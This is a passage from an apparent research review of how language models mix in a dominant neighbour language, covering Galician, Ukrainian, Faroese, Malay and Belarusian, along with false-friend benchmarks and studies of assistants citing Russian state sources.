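where the first sum runs over the expected languages and the second over the unexpected ones. Zero means that everything is in the one expected language. Their word labels come mainly from Lingua, a program that covers 75 languages, so unlike the pass rate, this method can in principle count a Portuguese word in a Spanish answer.

The formula has some odd consequences for neighbour languages, which a few invented answers make visible. The scores use natural logarithms.

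| Request | Labels in the answer | *H* |
|---|---|---|
| In Galician | 90% Galician, 10% Spanish | 0.24 |
| In Galician | 90% Galician, 1% each of ten other languages | 0.47 |
| In English, for a Galician answer | 90% Galician, 10% English | 2.08 |
| In English, for a Galician answer | 10% Galician, 90% English | 2.08 |

Wrong words that all come from Spanish score about half as much as the same number drawn from ten languages. This is reasonable for a measure of how erratic a model is, but interference from a dominant neighbour typically comes from one language. The last two rows have equal scores because Chen and colleagues count both the language of the request and the language of the answer as expected, and the formula treats all expected languages alike. For an answer with no Galician, the formula requires the logarithm of zero, so anyone using it has to decide how to score that case.

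Chen and colleagues applied the measure to the benchmark's answers from eight models. Line-level entropy agreed well with the line-level pass rate, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The correlation is negative because high entropy is bad and a high pass rate is good. For words, the correlation was only −0.5, and for same-language requests it was −0.31 and not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak agreement to the fact that the pass rate covers only English words in languages outside the Latin script. That is surely part of the reason, but errors in labelling single words would also weaken the correlation, and comparing two automatic measures cannot show which of them is wrong.

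Labelling single words by language is hardest for the kinds of language pairs this report covers. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) notes, in a study of Portuguese and Spanish, that similar languages are the most likely to share strings. A program that always gives *verbo* the same label will be wrong whenever the word appears in another language that uses it.

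Chen and colleagues also report less language confusion in low-resource languages, but they measured it in a security experiment, in which a model tries to reconstruct a text from the list of numbers that another program has converted it into. The result does not show that chatbots mix languages less when they write in smaller languages such as Galician or Faroese.

### Russian in Gemma's Ukrainian

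The Gemma experiment tested free writing in Ukrainian, which has far more text than Galician but far less than Russian, its dominant relative. Kiulian and colleagues trained the model with LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. Their 14,025 Ukrainian examples consisted of 10,000 instructions translated from an English collection, 3,063 school exam questions and 962 questions about Ukrainian topics. They then tested the model on multiple-choice exam questions and had people grade its answers to 100 open questions.

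| Gemma 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, Ukrainian history | 26.4% | 38.0% |
| Correct answers, language and literature | 19.0% | 21.7% |
| Points for answering in Ukrainian, of 100 | 85 | 54 |
| Points for grammar, of 100 | 35 | 19 |

Training on Ukrainian improved the model's exam results but made its Ukrainian much worse. A multiple-choice test alone would have shown only the improvement. GPT-4 scored 97 for answering in Ukrainian, so even in 2024 not all models scored this low.

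The mixed sentences appeared after this training. Kiulian and colleagues stress that the model inflected words of one language by the rules of the other, rather than merely alternating between Ukrainian and Russian words. In their examples, *olivtsov* has a Ukrainian stem and a Russian ending, while *podvali* ("in the basement") has a Russian stem and a Ukrainian ending. Ukrainian has *pidvali* and Russian has *podvale*.

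They liken the result to Azirivka, a joking name for the mixed speech of the former prime minister Mykola Azarov, and say that people in many Ukrainian cities use most of these forms. The model may well have learned some of them from surzhyk in its training text, so *olivtsov* did not necessarily originate with the model. The forecast's language is still wrong unless the user had asked for a mixed variety.

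There is good evidence that Russian caused these forms, because an ending such as *-ov* in this position has no other likely source. How often this happens is unknown, since the five sentences are only examples and the drop from 85 to 54 points may include answers in English. It is also unclear why the training had this effect. The translated instructions may have contained Russian forms, or brief training may have disrupted whatever kept the two languages apart. Kiulian and colleagues did not train a comparison model that could have distinguished between these explanations, and their findings don't establish that current Gemma models make the same mistakes.

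### Native judgements of Faroese

In *Family Matters* (Kunz, Debess and Simonsen, 2025), two native speakers, both trained linguists, rated Faroese text from four very small models of 360 million parameters each. All four were trained first on English and last on Faroese. In between, two were trained on Icelandic, while the other two came from a blend of models for five Scandinavian languages in which Icelandic had the greatest weight.

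In the first task, the models continued 100 unfinished sentences from news articles and academic papers. On a scale from 0 to 5, their average ratings were 3.9 to 4.0 for vocabulary, 3.5 to 3.6 for grammar, 3.1 to 3.2 for fluency and 2.9 to 3.0 for meaning. The models mostly used real Faroese words but had trouble producing sensible text. Kunz and colleagues saw no language mixing in this task.

They did see it in the second task, where many of the models' summaries mixed languages. For this task, they had first trained the models on 151 texts with summaries written by Claude Sonnet 4. One of the models' summaries begins in Faroese, continues with *lokaliserendre i*, which resembles Danish or Norwegian, then switches to something like Icelandic and ends in Faroese again. The correct Danish word is *lokaliserende*, so *lokaliserendre* resembles the forms used by Selinker's language learners,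 which belonged neither to their first language nor to the one they were learning.

In the similarity scores that Kunz and colleagues calculated, Faroese vocabulary is much closer to Icelandic (0.32) than to Danish (0.17). Its sentence structure is marginally closer to Danish (0.81) than to Icelandic (0.80).

The ratings do not measure interference, because Danish endings and other mistakes both lower the grammar score. But the experiment came close to a matched comparison that could measure it. Two of the models were trained on Danish, Norwegian and Swedish text and two were not, apart from any such text in the English and Faroese web pages. Counting the Danish-like forms in each set of summaries would show how much the additional languages contributed.

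In both the Ukrainian and the Faroese case, the mixing appeared after a little extra training for a task. Kunz and colleagues think that this tuning damaged the models' command of Faroese. The damage depended on the tuning method. The two models tuned with LoRA scored 1.8 and 2.0 for the language of their summaries, while the two tuned by training all their parameters scored 4.1 and 3.8. Kunz and colleagues warn that their settings may not have suited LoRA, so better settings might narrow this gap.

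### Exams do not test free writing

Luxembourgish is closely related to German, and nearly everyone who speaks it also reads German. *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams* (2025) gave models the tests that Luxembourg's national language institute uses for learners, and *LuxIT* (2025) reused them to measure the effect of training on Luxembourgish instructions. The tests contain 629 questions at six levels of difficulty, covering vocabulary, grammar, reading and understanding conversations. They are not publicly available, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

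However, the questions are multiple-choice. A model that picks the right Luxembourgish word from a list might still use the German one in its own writing, much as Gemma's exam results improved while its writing got worse. The wrong options for each question could easily include the German form and an equally plausible mistake unrelated to German. The pattern of wrong answers would then show whether the model chooses German forms more often than other errors, but it would still not show how the model writes.

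### English as the rival source

On the Language Confusion Benchmark, Llama 2 stayed in the right language in 98.5% of its answers in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese before post-training, but in only 6.0% afterwards. Marchisio and colleagues attribute the drop to post-training mostly in English, and an experiment with their own model, Command R, supports this explanation. Further training on English instructions alone lowered the model's line-level pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%, while a mixture with 10% of the instructions in other languages raised it to 98.3%.

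English can also affect text that contains no English words. Linguists use the term "translationese" for prose that shows traces of an original in another language. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models write this way when nobody has asked them to translate.

One study trained a classifier for each language to distinguish text by native writers from human translations of English text. The German, Spanish and Greek texts were speeches from the European Parliament, and those in Pashto, an Iranian language with little text online, were Wikipedia articles. The classifiers ignored topic and used features such as sentence length, the frequency of each small grammatical word and the order of parts of speech. They were right more than 99% of the time in the three European languages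 and 87.5% in Pashto. Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, then wrote comparable texts directly in each language. Both models were well over a year old when the study appeared.

The classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's German texts as translated and 37.6% of Llama's. The figures for Spanish were 56.6% and 34.7%. Llama's Spanish figure is probably too low, because the classifier treats frequent use of *el* ("the") as a sign of translation, and for some reason Llama used *el* less than half as often as Gemini or the human writers.

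Some of this could be common to language model output in any language, because the English texts also looked somewhat translated. With a cleaner set of speeches, though, the effect nearly disappeared in English, while the rate in German was still 18 to 26 percentage points higher.

Greek and Pashto texts looked translated less often than German and Spanish ones, which is surprising if models lean on English because they lack text in the other language. Valentini and colleagues suggest three explanations. German and Spanish training data probably contains more text translated from English. Greek and Pashto have freer word order, so English word order may stand out less in them. German and Spanish are also closer to English, which may make English patterns harder to suppress. This last explanation resembles Ringbom's finding in Finland that Swedish left more traces in learners' English than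 Finnish did. The study's results don't show which explanation is right. The Pashto result is the weakest because there were only 100 test texts of each kind and the native articles may themselves be translations.

For a language such as Belarusian, these findings mean that a translated-sounding sentence is not good evidence of Russian influence. The classifiers cannot identify the source language because they were trained only to recognise translation from English. Researchers could run a second classifier, trained on human translations from Russian into Belarusian, alongside one trained on translations from English. Translations from different languages leave partly different traces, so text that only the Russian classifier flagged would be a reasonable candidate for Russian influence.

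### Using a language model as the judge

Rules about scripts and words work poorly for close languages, so researchers may prefer to ask another language model whether a text sounds right. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this for Galician in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They used Galician as one test case for a training method that makes models forget less of what they already know. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B on instructions that GPT-5.2 had translated from English into Galician.

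The judge then compared two answers to the same prompt, one from the original model and one from the trained model, shown in random order. Its instructions were to ignore facts and helpfulness and to consider whether each answer was in Galician, whether it sounded native or showed "Spanish/Portuguese interference", and whether it switched languages midway. It then gave one of five verdicts, ranging from "significantly better" for one answer to "significantly better" for the other, with a tie in the middle. Trained with the new method, the Qwen model scored 90% and the Llama model 98.5%, where 50% would mean no difference from the original.

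These numbers probably show a real improvement in Galician overall, but they don't show that interference fell. The judge gives a single verdict covering three questions, so a model that used to answer in Spanish and now answers in Galician with Spanish grammar would win easily. Prashant and colleagues do not name the judge model or report a comparison with native speakers. The evaluation may also be circular, because GPT-5.2 wrote the Galician training text and a judge with similar habits could rate those habits as good Galician.

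A judge that looks accurate may still be unsuitable for counting rare errors. Suppose a Galician text of 1,000 words contains 10 Spanish intrusions. A judge that finds 8 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 words will report about 28 intrusions, 20 of which are correct Galician. The false alarms would probably fall mainly on words that resemble Spanish, such as *ventá* ("window"), so training a model to score well with this judge would teach it to avoid correct words.

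Researchers could measure both kinds of mistake before relying on a judge. They would take texts by good Galician writers, replace some words and constructions with Spanish ones, leave others untouched, and compare the judge's marks with the known changes. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so native speakers would also have to mark a sample of real model output. Today's models are far better than those in the 2023 study of mixed text and might do well on such a test.

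Native raters can miss interference too. In the study by Valentini and colleagues, the German rater marked none of the sampled Gemini sentences as translated, although the classifier had flagged 60.2% of Gemini's full texts. The comparison is rough, because the rater saw single sentences from a set of only 60 and was one of the researchers. But it makes sense that a reader would miss what the classifier found, because one of its strongest signs of native German was frequent use of *auch* ("also"), and a single sentence can be correct without it. The raters mostly cited unusual words to justify their verdicts.

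Kunz and colleagues show how much preparation good ratings need. Their two linguists discussed sample texts together and refined the guidelines, then rated about ten texts separately and met to settle their disagreements before continuing alone. Even so, their scores correlated at only 0.55 for the continued sentences, though at 0.88 for the summaries, which had coarser criteria. Raters of interference would also need to know the neighbour's language well enough to recognise its traces, and to agree on a standard beforehand. A Galician who favours the spelling close to Portuguese, for example, would not mark *língua* as an error.

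## Shared words with different meanings

When a model writes *budet* in a Ukrainian sentence, the spelling shows that the word is Russian, but spelling does not reveal interference between false friends, which look the same in both languages and differ in meaning. *Polisi* means "police" in Indonesian and "policy" in Malay, and *pagi* means "morning" in Indonesian and "stingray" in Tagalog, the main language of the Manila region. If a model writes *polisi* in a Malay text, only the meaning shows whether it is following Malay or Indonesian.

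False friends are a good test of interference because researchers know in advance which mistake to look for. A model influenced by Indonesian should take the Malay word "polisi" ("policy") to mean "police", whereas a model that has never learned the word could guess almost anything.

Models generally understand words in context. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025) found that they could explain what a word meant in context with up to 98% accuracy. Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, concludes that the best models now match specialised systems at choosing between a word's meanings but still often get the less common ones wrong. For a model trained on much more Indonesian than Malay, the Malay meaning of *polisi*, "policy", is probably the less common one.

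### A test made of false friends

*Thank You, Stingray* (Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced StingrayBench, the first benchmark of this kind. The title refers to *selamat pagi*, which means "good morning" in Indonesian and "thank you, stingray" in Tagalog. The benchmark has 446 false friends and 259 true cognates, here meaning words that look the same and mean the same, for a total of 705 items. Indonesian and Malay account for 134 false friends and 52 true cognates, and Indonesian and Tagalog account for 100 false friends and 58 true cognates. The remaining 361 items pair English with German and Chinese with Japanese, all large languages.

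A native speaker of one language wrote a sentence, such as the Indonesian *Pagi ini saya begitu senang* ("This morning I feel so happy"). A native speaker of the other language translated it correctly, here into the Tagalog *Ako ay masaya ngayong umaga*, and then replaced *umaga* with the false friend *pagi*. The result means "Today's stingray, I feel happy". Most false friends have two test items, one starting from each language. Some have only one because their meanings partly overlap. For example, *pelatih* means "trainer" in both Indonesian and Malay, but in Malay it can also mean "trainee".

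The benchmark has two kinds of question, both in English. In the first, the model is given the two sentences and must choose which is more appropriate in meaning, or "both". In the second, it is given a single sentence and must judge whether the word is used correctly. Guessing would score 33% on the first and 50% on the second.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested models with 0.3 billion to 70 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o mini, whose size is not public. The best models were nearly perfect on true cognates, but most scored close to chance on false friends. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

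Indonesian and Malay were the harder of the two regional pairs, and larger models did no better than smaller ones on the pair's false friends. Scores for Indonesian and Tagalog tended to be higher, although models usually have less Tagalog than Malay text to learn from. In mC4, for instance, Malay makes up 0.21% of the text and Tagalog 0.03%. Cahyawijaya and colleagues suggest that Indonesian and Malay are harder to tell apart because they are so similar.

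That is plausible, but the test may exaggerate the difference. The Indonesian and Malay words always have identical spellings, while the Tagalog words could differ from the Indonesian ones by a letter, as in *aku* and *ako* ("I"), which gives the model a clue. Also, the altered Tagalog sentence about the stingray is odd in any case, whereas a Malay sentence that uses *polisi* for "police" may be nearly correct Indonesian, and is wrong only because it is supposed to be Malay.

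### Scoring bias and comprehension

StingrayBench has two scores, both based on a model's accuracy in the first language, *x*, and in the second, *y*. The bias score treats these as a point on a graph and measures how far its angle is from the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal:

bias = (θ − 45°) / 45°, where θ = arctan(*y* / *x*)

A negative score means a bias towards the first language and a positive score a bias towards the second. The comprehension score is the point's distance from zero, scaled so that a perfect model scores 1:

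comprehension = √(*x*² + *y*²) / √2

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in Indonesian and 40% in Malay. The angle is arctan(0.4 / 0.8), or 26.6°, which gives a bias of −0.41, towards Indonesian. Comprehension is √(0.64 + 0.16) / √2, or 0.63. The table compares this model with other invented ones.

| Accuracy, first / second language | Angle | Bias | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 40% | 26.6° | −0.41 | 0.63 |
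| 33% / 33% (guessing among three) | 45° | 0 | 0.33 |
| 50% / 50% (guessing yes or no) | 45° | 0 | 0.50 |
| 70% / 70% | 45° | 0 | 0.70 |
| 100% / 0% | 0° | −1 | 0.71 |

A model that guesses is equally bad in both languages, so its bias is zero. Every model had a low bias on false friends, but most were close to guessing, so the low bias is not evidence that the models kept the two languages apart. The last two rows show a weakness in the comprehension score, which is slightly higher for a model that fails completely in one language than for one that is right 70% of the time in both.

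The three-option question can even reverse the measured bias. Suppose a model always takes *polisi* to mean "police". When the Indonesian sentence is the correct one, the altered Malay sentence also makes sense with this meaning, so the model answers "both" and is always wrong. When the Malay sentence is the correct one, neither makes sense, but there is no "neither" option, so the model guesses and is right a third of the time. If accuracy is grouped by which sentence is correct, the model scores 0% for Indonesian and 33% for Malay, a bias of +1 towards Malay. The yes/no question would give the same model a bias of −1, towards Indonesian. Cahyawijaya and colleagues combine the two tasks, so some of the bias could cancel out.

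Strong bias did appear on true cognates, but it did not always favour the language with more text. Some models, such as the largest mT0, favoured that language, while the Llama 3 models and BLOOMZ favoured the one with less text. Cahyawijaya and colleagues' summary that models tend to favour languages with more text is therefore too simple.

A better measure of Indonesian influence would use only the wrong answers. If a model wrongly answers "both" more often when the correct answer is the Indonesian meaning than when it is the Malay meaning, the model is probably applying Indonesian meanings to Malay.

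### Newer models and a different pair

Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni (2026), in *When Similar Means Different*, used the same three options to test newer models on Arabic and Hebrew. The two languages are related but use different scripts, so their false friends sound alike but are written differently. For example, Arabic *kharif* means autumn, while Hebrew *khoref* means winter. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 16 models they tested.

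| Model | True cognates | False friends |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 91.5 | 50.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.7 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.0 | 50.1 |

GPT-5.4 did much better on false friends than GPT-4o, but it still missed more than four in ten. Most of Gemma's mistakes on false friends were the answer "both", which a model would give if it applied one language's meaning to the other. But a model biased toward answering "both" would make the same mistake, and would also do well on true cognates, for which "both" is always correct. DeepSeek seems to have the opposite bias. Some of the gap between the two columns therefore reflects bias toward particular answers.

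Neither benchmark includes sentences with an unrelated wrong word, such as "bicycle" in place of "winter". If a model accepted those just as often, it would have trouble detecting nonsense in general, and the similar word in the other language would have little to do with its errors.

Gemma was correct about 55% of the time when only the Arabic sentence was correct and 61% when only the Hebrew one was. This small difference gives little reason to think that one language dominated the other. When given only the two words, GPT-4o correctly identified 71.4% of the false friends, twice its score on the sentences. A model may therefore distinguish the meanings of two words and still accept one of them in the wrong context.

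A Dutch-English experiment suggests how a word from a neighbouring language can gain an advantage regardless of its meaning. In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small model on about 300 million tokens of Dutch and 100 million of English. The versions differed in which look-alike words shared one embedding across both languages. The look-alikes included false friends such as *brand*, which means "fire" in Dutch.

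False friends with a shared embedding and words with the same meaning in both languages were easier for the model to predict than comparable words found in only one language. The advantage depended mainly on how often the word appeared in the training data. Bilingual people, however, read false friends either more slowly than other words or at the same speed. The extra English examples of *brand* apparently made the model more likely to predict the word in Dutch, even though those examples had nothing to do with fire. Something similar could make a model overuse a Malay word that is common in Indonesian, adding to the competition between familiar and correct words described earlier. The experiment measured only how well the models predicted words, so it does not show that they used any in the wrong sense.

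### Meanings that spread without a shared spelling

A model can also confuse two words because they are translations of each other. Russian *yazyk* means both "tongue" and "language", while Belarusian normally uses *jazyk* for the tongue and *mova* for a language. A model that treats *mova* as the equivalent of *yazyk* might use *mova* for the tongue, although the two words look nothing alike.

*Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag, 2026) studied this kind of error with English as the main suspected source. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B wrote in French that trees were tied together with *cravates*, a word only for the ties people wear. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 used the Chinese word for a matchstick to refer to a football match.

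Badanin and colleagues took 100 English words with many meanings and had GPT-4o translate them into nine languages. Sixteen models then had to list exactly five meanings for each translated word, with three example sentences per meaning. The prompt was in the same language as the word. Another model compared the meanings with dictionary entries and rejected those it could not match. The share of rejected meanings, which the researchers call the spilling rate, ranged from 20% for Apertus 70B, a Swiss model, to 41% for Llama 3.1 8B.

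These rates are a poor measure of how often models make such mistakes in ordinary writing, because models are asked for five meanings and a word may have fewer. If a dictionary lists only two, even a model that knows both can hardly avoid getting the other three wrong, a rate of 60%. Badanin and colleagues therefore present the rate as a way to rank models. The judging model also agreed with native speakers only 77% of the time.

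When rejected meanings from Llama models were translated into English and compared with an English dictionary, about 70% matched. This suggests that English was a major source of the wrong meanings, but the figure needs a comparison. The original words were chosen for their many English meanings, so even a random guess might match one of them. Checking the rejected German meanings against a French dictionary, for example, would show how many match a language that had no special role in the test.

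The results for Spanish are another reason for caution. Averaged over the 16 models, the rate was 41% in Spanish but 21% in Portuguese and 19% in Italian. English is unlikely to influence Spanish twice as much as it influences two closely related languages. Badanin and colleagues mention gaps in the dictionaries as a possible explanation, and this seems the most likely one.

All nine languages are large, so the study does not measure how a dominant neighbour influences a smaller language. Researchers could adapt the method by translating Russian words with many meanings into Belarusian and checking the rejected meanings against both Russian and English dictionaries. Badanin and colleagues plan to study related pairs such as Russian and Bulgarian.

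### Wrong meanings in ordinary tasks

Models can also confuse such words in tasks not designed to test for false friends. *DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 12 South-East Asian languages, gives an example from school mathematics problems. The word *lawas* means "week" in Ilocano, a language of the northern Philippines, but "body" in Cebuano, a related language from further south. In several wrong solutions to Ilocano problems, models wrote about bodies or health instead of time.

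This is more direct evidence than a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, because the written reasoning shows which meaning the model used. However, Han and colleagues give no count and say that this was not the main type of failure. Such errors cannot have been common in the strongest models. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 96.4% of the problems in the eight languages with less text, so mistakes of all kinds affected fewer than 4% of its answers there. Gemma 3 27B solved only 68.8% of the Ilocano problems, so such errors could have been more common in its answers.

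Cebuano is also a doubtful example of a dominant neighbour. Han and colleagues class it as a language with little text, and *lawas* means "body" in other languages of the central Philippines too. The errors show that a model can take a word's meaning from a related language, though not necessarily from the largest one in the region.

*Adapting Definition Modeling for New Languages* (Kazakouskaya, Mickus and Siewert, 2025) found little sign of Russian influence in models trained to define Belarusian words. The study started with three models that already wrote dictionary definitions, one each in Russian, Norwegian and English, and trained each further on up to 40,105 Belarusian examples. In each example, the model had to define a word used in a sentence. If knowing a closely related language made much difference, for better or worse, the Russian model should have stood out.

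The scores below measure how much the models' definitions overlap with the dictionary's, mainly in strings of letters, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Starting model | No Belarusian training | 1% of the examples | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 9.9 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| Norwegian | 0.8 | 14.2 | 22.7 |
| English | 2.1 | 14.3 | 22.7 |

The Russian model's lead disappeared after about 400 examples. Russian text never made up more than 2% of the retrained models' output, and was usually a single word or the Russian letter и. The study is good evidence that, for this task, a little Belarusian training is enough to keep Russian forms out.

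The comparison is weaker evidence about meanings. All three models, including the Norwegian and English versions, were built from mT0-XL, a multilingual model already trained on Russian text, so the comparison tests only the effect of the last stage of training before Belarusian. The overlap scores also do not distinguish Russian meanings from other wrong meanings. A native speaker checked the definitions of 77 words, but only 27 are spelled the same as a Russian word, and some of those may mean the same in both languages. Kazakouskaya and colleagues do not report separate results for these 27 words.

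A model can write well and still get the meaning wrong. After training on all the examples, the native speaker rated the model's definitions 0.86 out of 1 for fluency but only 0.60 for how well they conveyed the meaning. Some of the errors look like a lack of knowledge. One definition explained *bankavać*, "to act as banker in a card game", as joining a bank, and another explained *čajavyja*, "tips", as a fine paid with tea. The model seems to have guessed from the Belarusian words for "bank" and "tea". Following Russian would have helped, because it has almost identical words with the correct meanings, *bankovat* and *chayevye*.

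### Why users miss a wrong meaning

A false friend is harder to spot than a foreign word, which often looks wrong, because readers can detect it only if the sentence makes no sense. Badanin and colleagues say that native speakers recognise such errors immediately. This is plausible when the result is absurd, such as trees tied together with neckties, but it cannot be true of every case. *Polisi itu gagal* means "the police officer failed" in Indonesian and "the policy failed" in Malay. If a model uses this sentence in a Malay news summary about a police officer, the reader gets a correct sentence with the wrong information.

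Readers who know the neighbour's language may also miss the error, because they recognise the meaning the word has in that language. Most Belarusians know Russian, so if a model tells them to lie down on the *dyvan*, they will probably take it to mean the sofa, as in Russian. A reader who knows only the Belarusian meaning will lie down on the carpet. This mistake is harmless, but a similar one in a warning about medicine could matter.

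Some influence from a neighbouring language is so familiar that people no longer notice it. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) discusses calques from Russian, which are Russian expressions translated piece by piece into Ukrainian. It describes them as fluent and frequent in everyday speech, but non-standard. It adds that they cannot appear in a benchmark made for English or Russian, so translating an existing test into Ukrainian would not reveal them.

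User complaints are a poor guide to how common these errors are. People will report Russian words in a Belarusian answer more often than Belarusian words used with Russian meanings, even if a model produces both equally often.

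## Facts and political claims taken from the neighbour's language

An answer in faultless Ukrainian can still give the Russian account of a war or a soup. People who worry about this usually reason as follows:

1. The smaller language has little text on the topic.
2. A model answering in that language therefore draws on text in the neighbour's language.
3. The neighbour's text is wrong or partisan about the smaller community.
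4. So the answer repeats the neighbour's mistakes or its politics.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but each can be false. A language with little text overall may have plenty on local matters, and Latvian media surely cover Latvian elections more closely than Russian media do. A model may have learned the Russian account of an event and still leave it out of its Ukrainian answers. Text in Russian comes from Ukrainian journalists, Russian exiles and Latvian news sites as well as the Russian state.

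Most of the research concerns Russian. Its findings may not apply to a pair such as Galician and Spanish, where no government runs a comparable propaganda campaign.

### Where 433 dishes come from

Food is a fairly uncontentious subject for a test, because researchers can usually find out where a dish comes from. In *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?*, Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues (2025) present a test called BORSCH. They took dish names from Wikidata, a public database, and found more by searching web text for phrases that often precede a dish, such as "how to cook". This gave them 1,147 dishes in Russian and 823 in Ukrainian. They had names in both languages for 433 dishes from post-Soviet countries. Annotators researched each dish's country or countries of origin, and a second annotator largely agreed with their labels.

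The researchers then asked Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B, two models from 2024, where each dish came from. They used open questions in five different wordings, and showed photographs of the dishes to related models that accept images. The score for each answer compares the countries the model named with the correct ones:

score = countries on both lists / countries on either list

For a dish from both Russia and Ukraine, the answer "Ukraine" scores 1/2 and "Ukraine and Poland" scores 1/3.

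The models named both Russia and Ukraine too often, whether asked in Russian or Ukrainian, and did poorly on dishes from the Caucasus and Central Asia. For the 35% of dishes that come from both Russia and Ukraine, the models named Russia more often when asked in Russian and Ukraine more often when asked in Ukrainian. If their answers to Ukrainian questions simply came from Russian text, they should have named Russia more often in both languages.

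Russian may still have influenced the Ukrainian answers, because the preference for the home country was generally stronger in Russian. But a model that knows nothing about a dish might well guess Russia because it is much the larger country. Lack of knowledge certainly played a part in another case. When Lavrouk and colleagues asked several popular models in Russian about *kivirma*, a pastry from the Moldovan region of Gagauzia, each named a different post-Soviet country. If the models had all learned the same mistake from Russian, they would presumably have agreed.

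### Russian names in Ukrainian text

Russian and Ukrainian names for a dish often differ by only a few letters, as with Russian *pirog* and Ukrainian *pyrih*, a kind of pie. Lavrouk and colleagues counted both forms in mC4, a 2019 web collection. In the Ukrainian part, 41% of the mentions of these dishes used the Russian name, while in the Russian part 17% used the Ukrainian name. The researchers attribute the difference to surzhyk, a mix of Ukrainian and Russian. Russian pages mislabelled as Ukrainian may also explain some of it.

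On Ukrainian questions about a dish's origin, the models scored lowest when the dish's Russian and Ukrainian names were about equally common in Ukrainian text. They scored higher on dishes that usually went by one name, even if that name was Russian. The pattern was clear in Qwen and faint in Llama. The models were also better at naming a dish from a photograph when one name dominated, especially if it was the Ukrainian one.

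Mixed naming may split what a model learns about a dish between two words, but the rarity of some dishes could also explain the errors. The researchers grouped dishes by the difference between their Ukrainian and Russian mention counts. A dish with four Ukrainian mentions and three Russian ones has a difference of one, while only a common dish can have a difference of 10,000. The group with nearly equal counts probably includes many rare dishes, which models would get wrong even if nobody mixed the languages. Comparing dishes with the same total number of mentions would show whether the mixing itself does any harm.

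Lavrouk and colleagues also counted how often each dish appeared in the same document as its true country, and how often it appeared with other countries. The models did better on dishes that often appeared with the right country, but the share of correct pairings mattered more than the number. A dish that appears with its true country in 900 of 1,000 documents should be easier for the models than one that does so in 5,000 of 10,000.

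The researchers read 400 examples in each language to find out where the wrong pairings came from. In Russian and Ukrainian, unlike in English, many came from errors in extracting text from web pages. Other causes included words with more than one meaning, passing mentions of a place, and false statements about a dish's origin. Much of the misleading text about food therefore seems to be messy rather than partisan.

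A last experiment supports the premise that models provide less information in the smaller language. The models described each dish's appearance, a program translated the description into English, an image generator drew a picture from it, and another program compared the picture with real photographs. Pictures based on Russian descriptions matched the photographs better than those based on Ukrainian descriptions, even for dishes from Ukraine. Some of the gap could come from the translation step. If the gap is real, the models contain information about Ukrainian food that they can express in Russian but not in Ukrainian. That would be a lack of knowledge in Ukrainian rather than a Russian account of Ukrainian food.

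### What assistants cite in Latvian

Assistants that search the web list their sources, so researchers can check directly whether answers in a smaller language rely on the neighbour's media. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) reports such a check for the Latvian parliamentary election of October 2026. Over ten weeks, the researchers, who work with the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, put 54 questions to Claude, Gemini and the search assistants of OpenAI and Google, and collected 18,263 answers in three languages.

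The table gives the percentage of answers that cited at least one source linked to a hostile state. The stricter figures come from Propastop, an Estonian blog about disinformation, which summarised the study in *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026).

| Language of the question | Owned or influenced by a hostile state | Owned by one |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6 | 17.8 |
| English | 9.8 | 6.6 |
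| Latvian | 4.0 | 1.4 |

Latvian has the least text of the three languages, but answers in Latvian cited Russian state sources least often. Answers in English cited them at more than twice the Latvian rate. The argument's first premise is false, at least on this topic, because Latvian media write a great deal about Latvian elections.

The high figure for Russian matters to Latvia's Russian speakers, who may get a different picture of their country's politics from the one Latvian speakers get. It does not show interference as defined here, though, because the questions and answers were both in Russian.

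The wider category, "influenced", depends partly on the researchers' judgement. The assistants' most-cited source, bb.lv, was a Russian-language site based in Latvia, which the study included because its reporting followed Kremlin narratives. Counting only sources owned by a hostile state avoids this judgement, and the Russian figure is then almost 13 times the Latvian one.

A similar study of Sweden's election, which Propastop also summarises, found such sources in 20.9% of Russian answers and 0.1% of Swedish ones. The figures for Arabic and Somali were below 1%. Somali has very little text, so a shortage of text alone does not lead assistants to hostile sources. The Latvian figure, 4.0%, is 40 times the Swedish one. Russian influence on the Latvian answers might explain this, but so might the Latvian study's questions, which covered history, language policy and minority rights. Assistants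 cited such sources most on these subjects. Up to 80% of answers about whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers cited them.

An answer can cite a Russian state source without repeating a falsehood, and answers to questions with checkable facts were mostly correct. Claude, for example, cited Russia's Central Election Commission on how Latvians vote, although Latvian authorities publish the same information. But the answers gave readers little help in judging the sources. Only 5.4% of answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such.

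### The Estonian propaganda benchmark

In 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models without web search, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. It asked them 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives, in Estonian, English and Russian. The test is part of the institute's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, a public ranking of models on six benchmarks of Estonian language, knowledge and safety.

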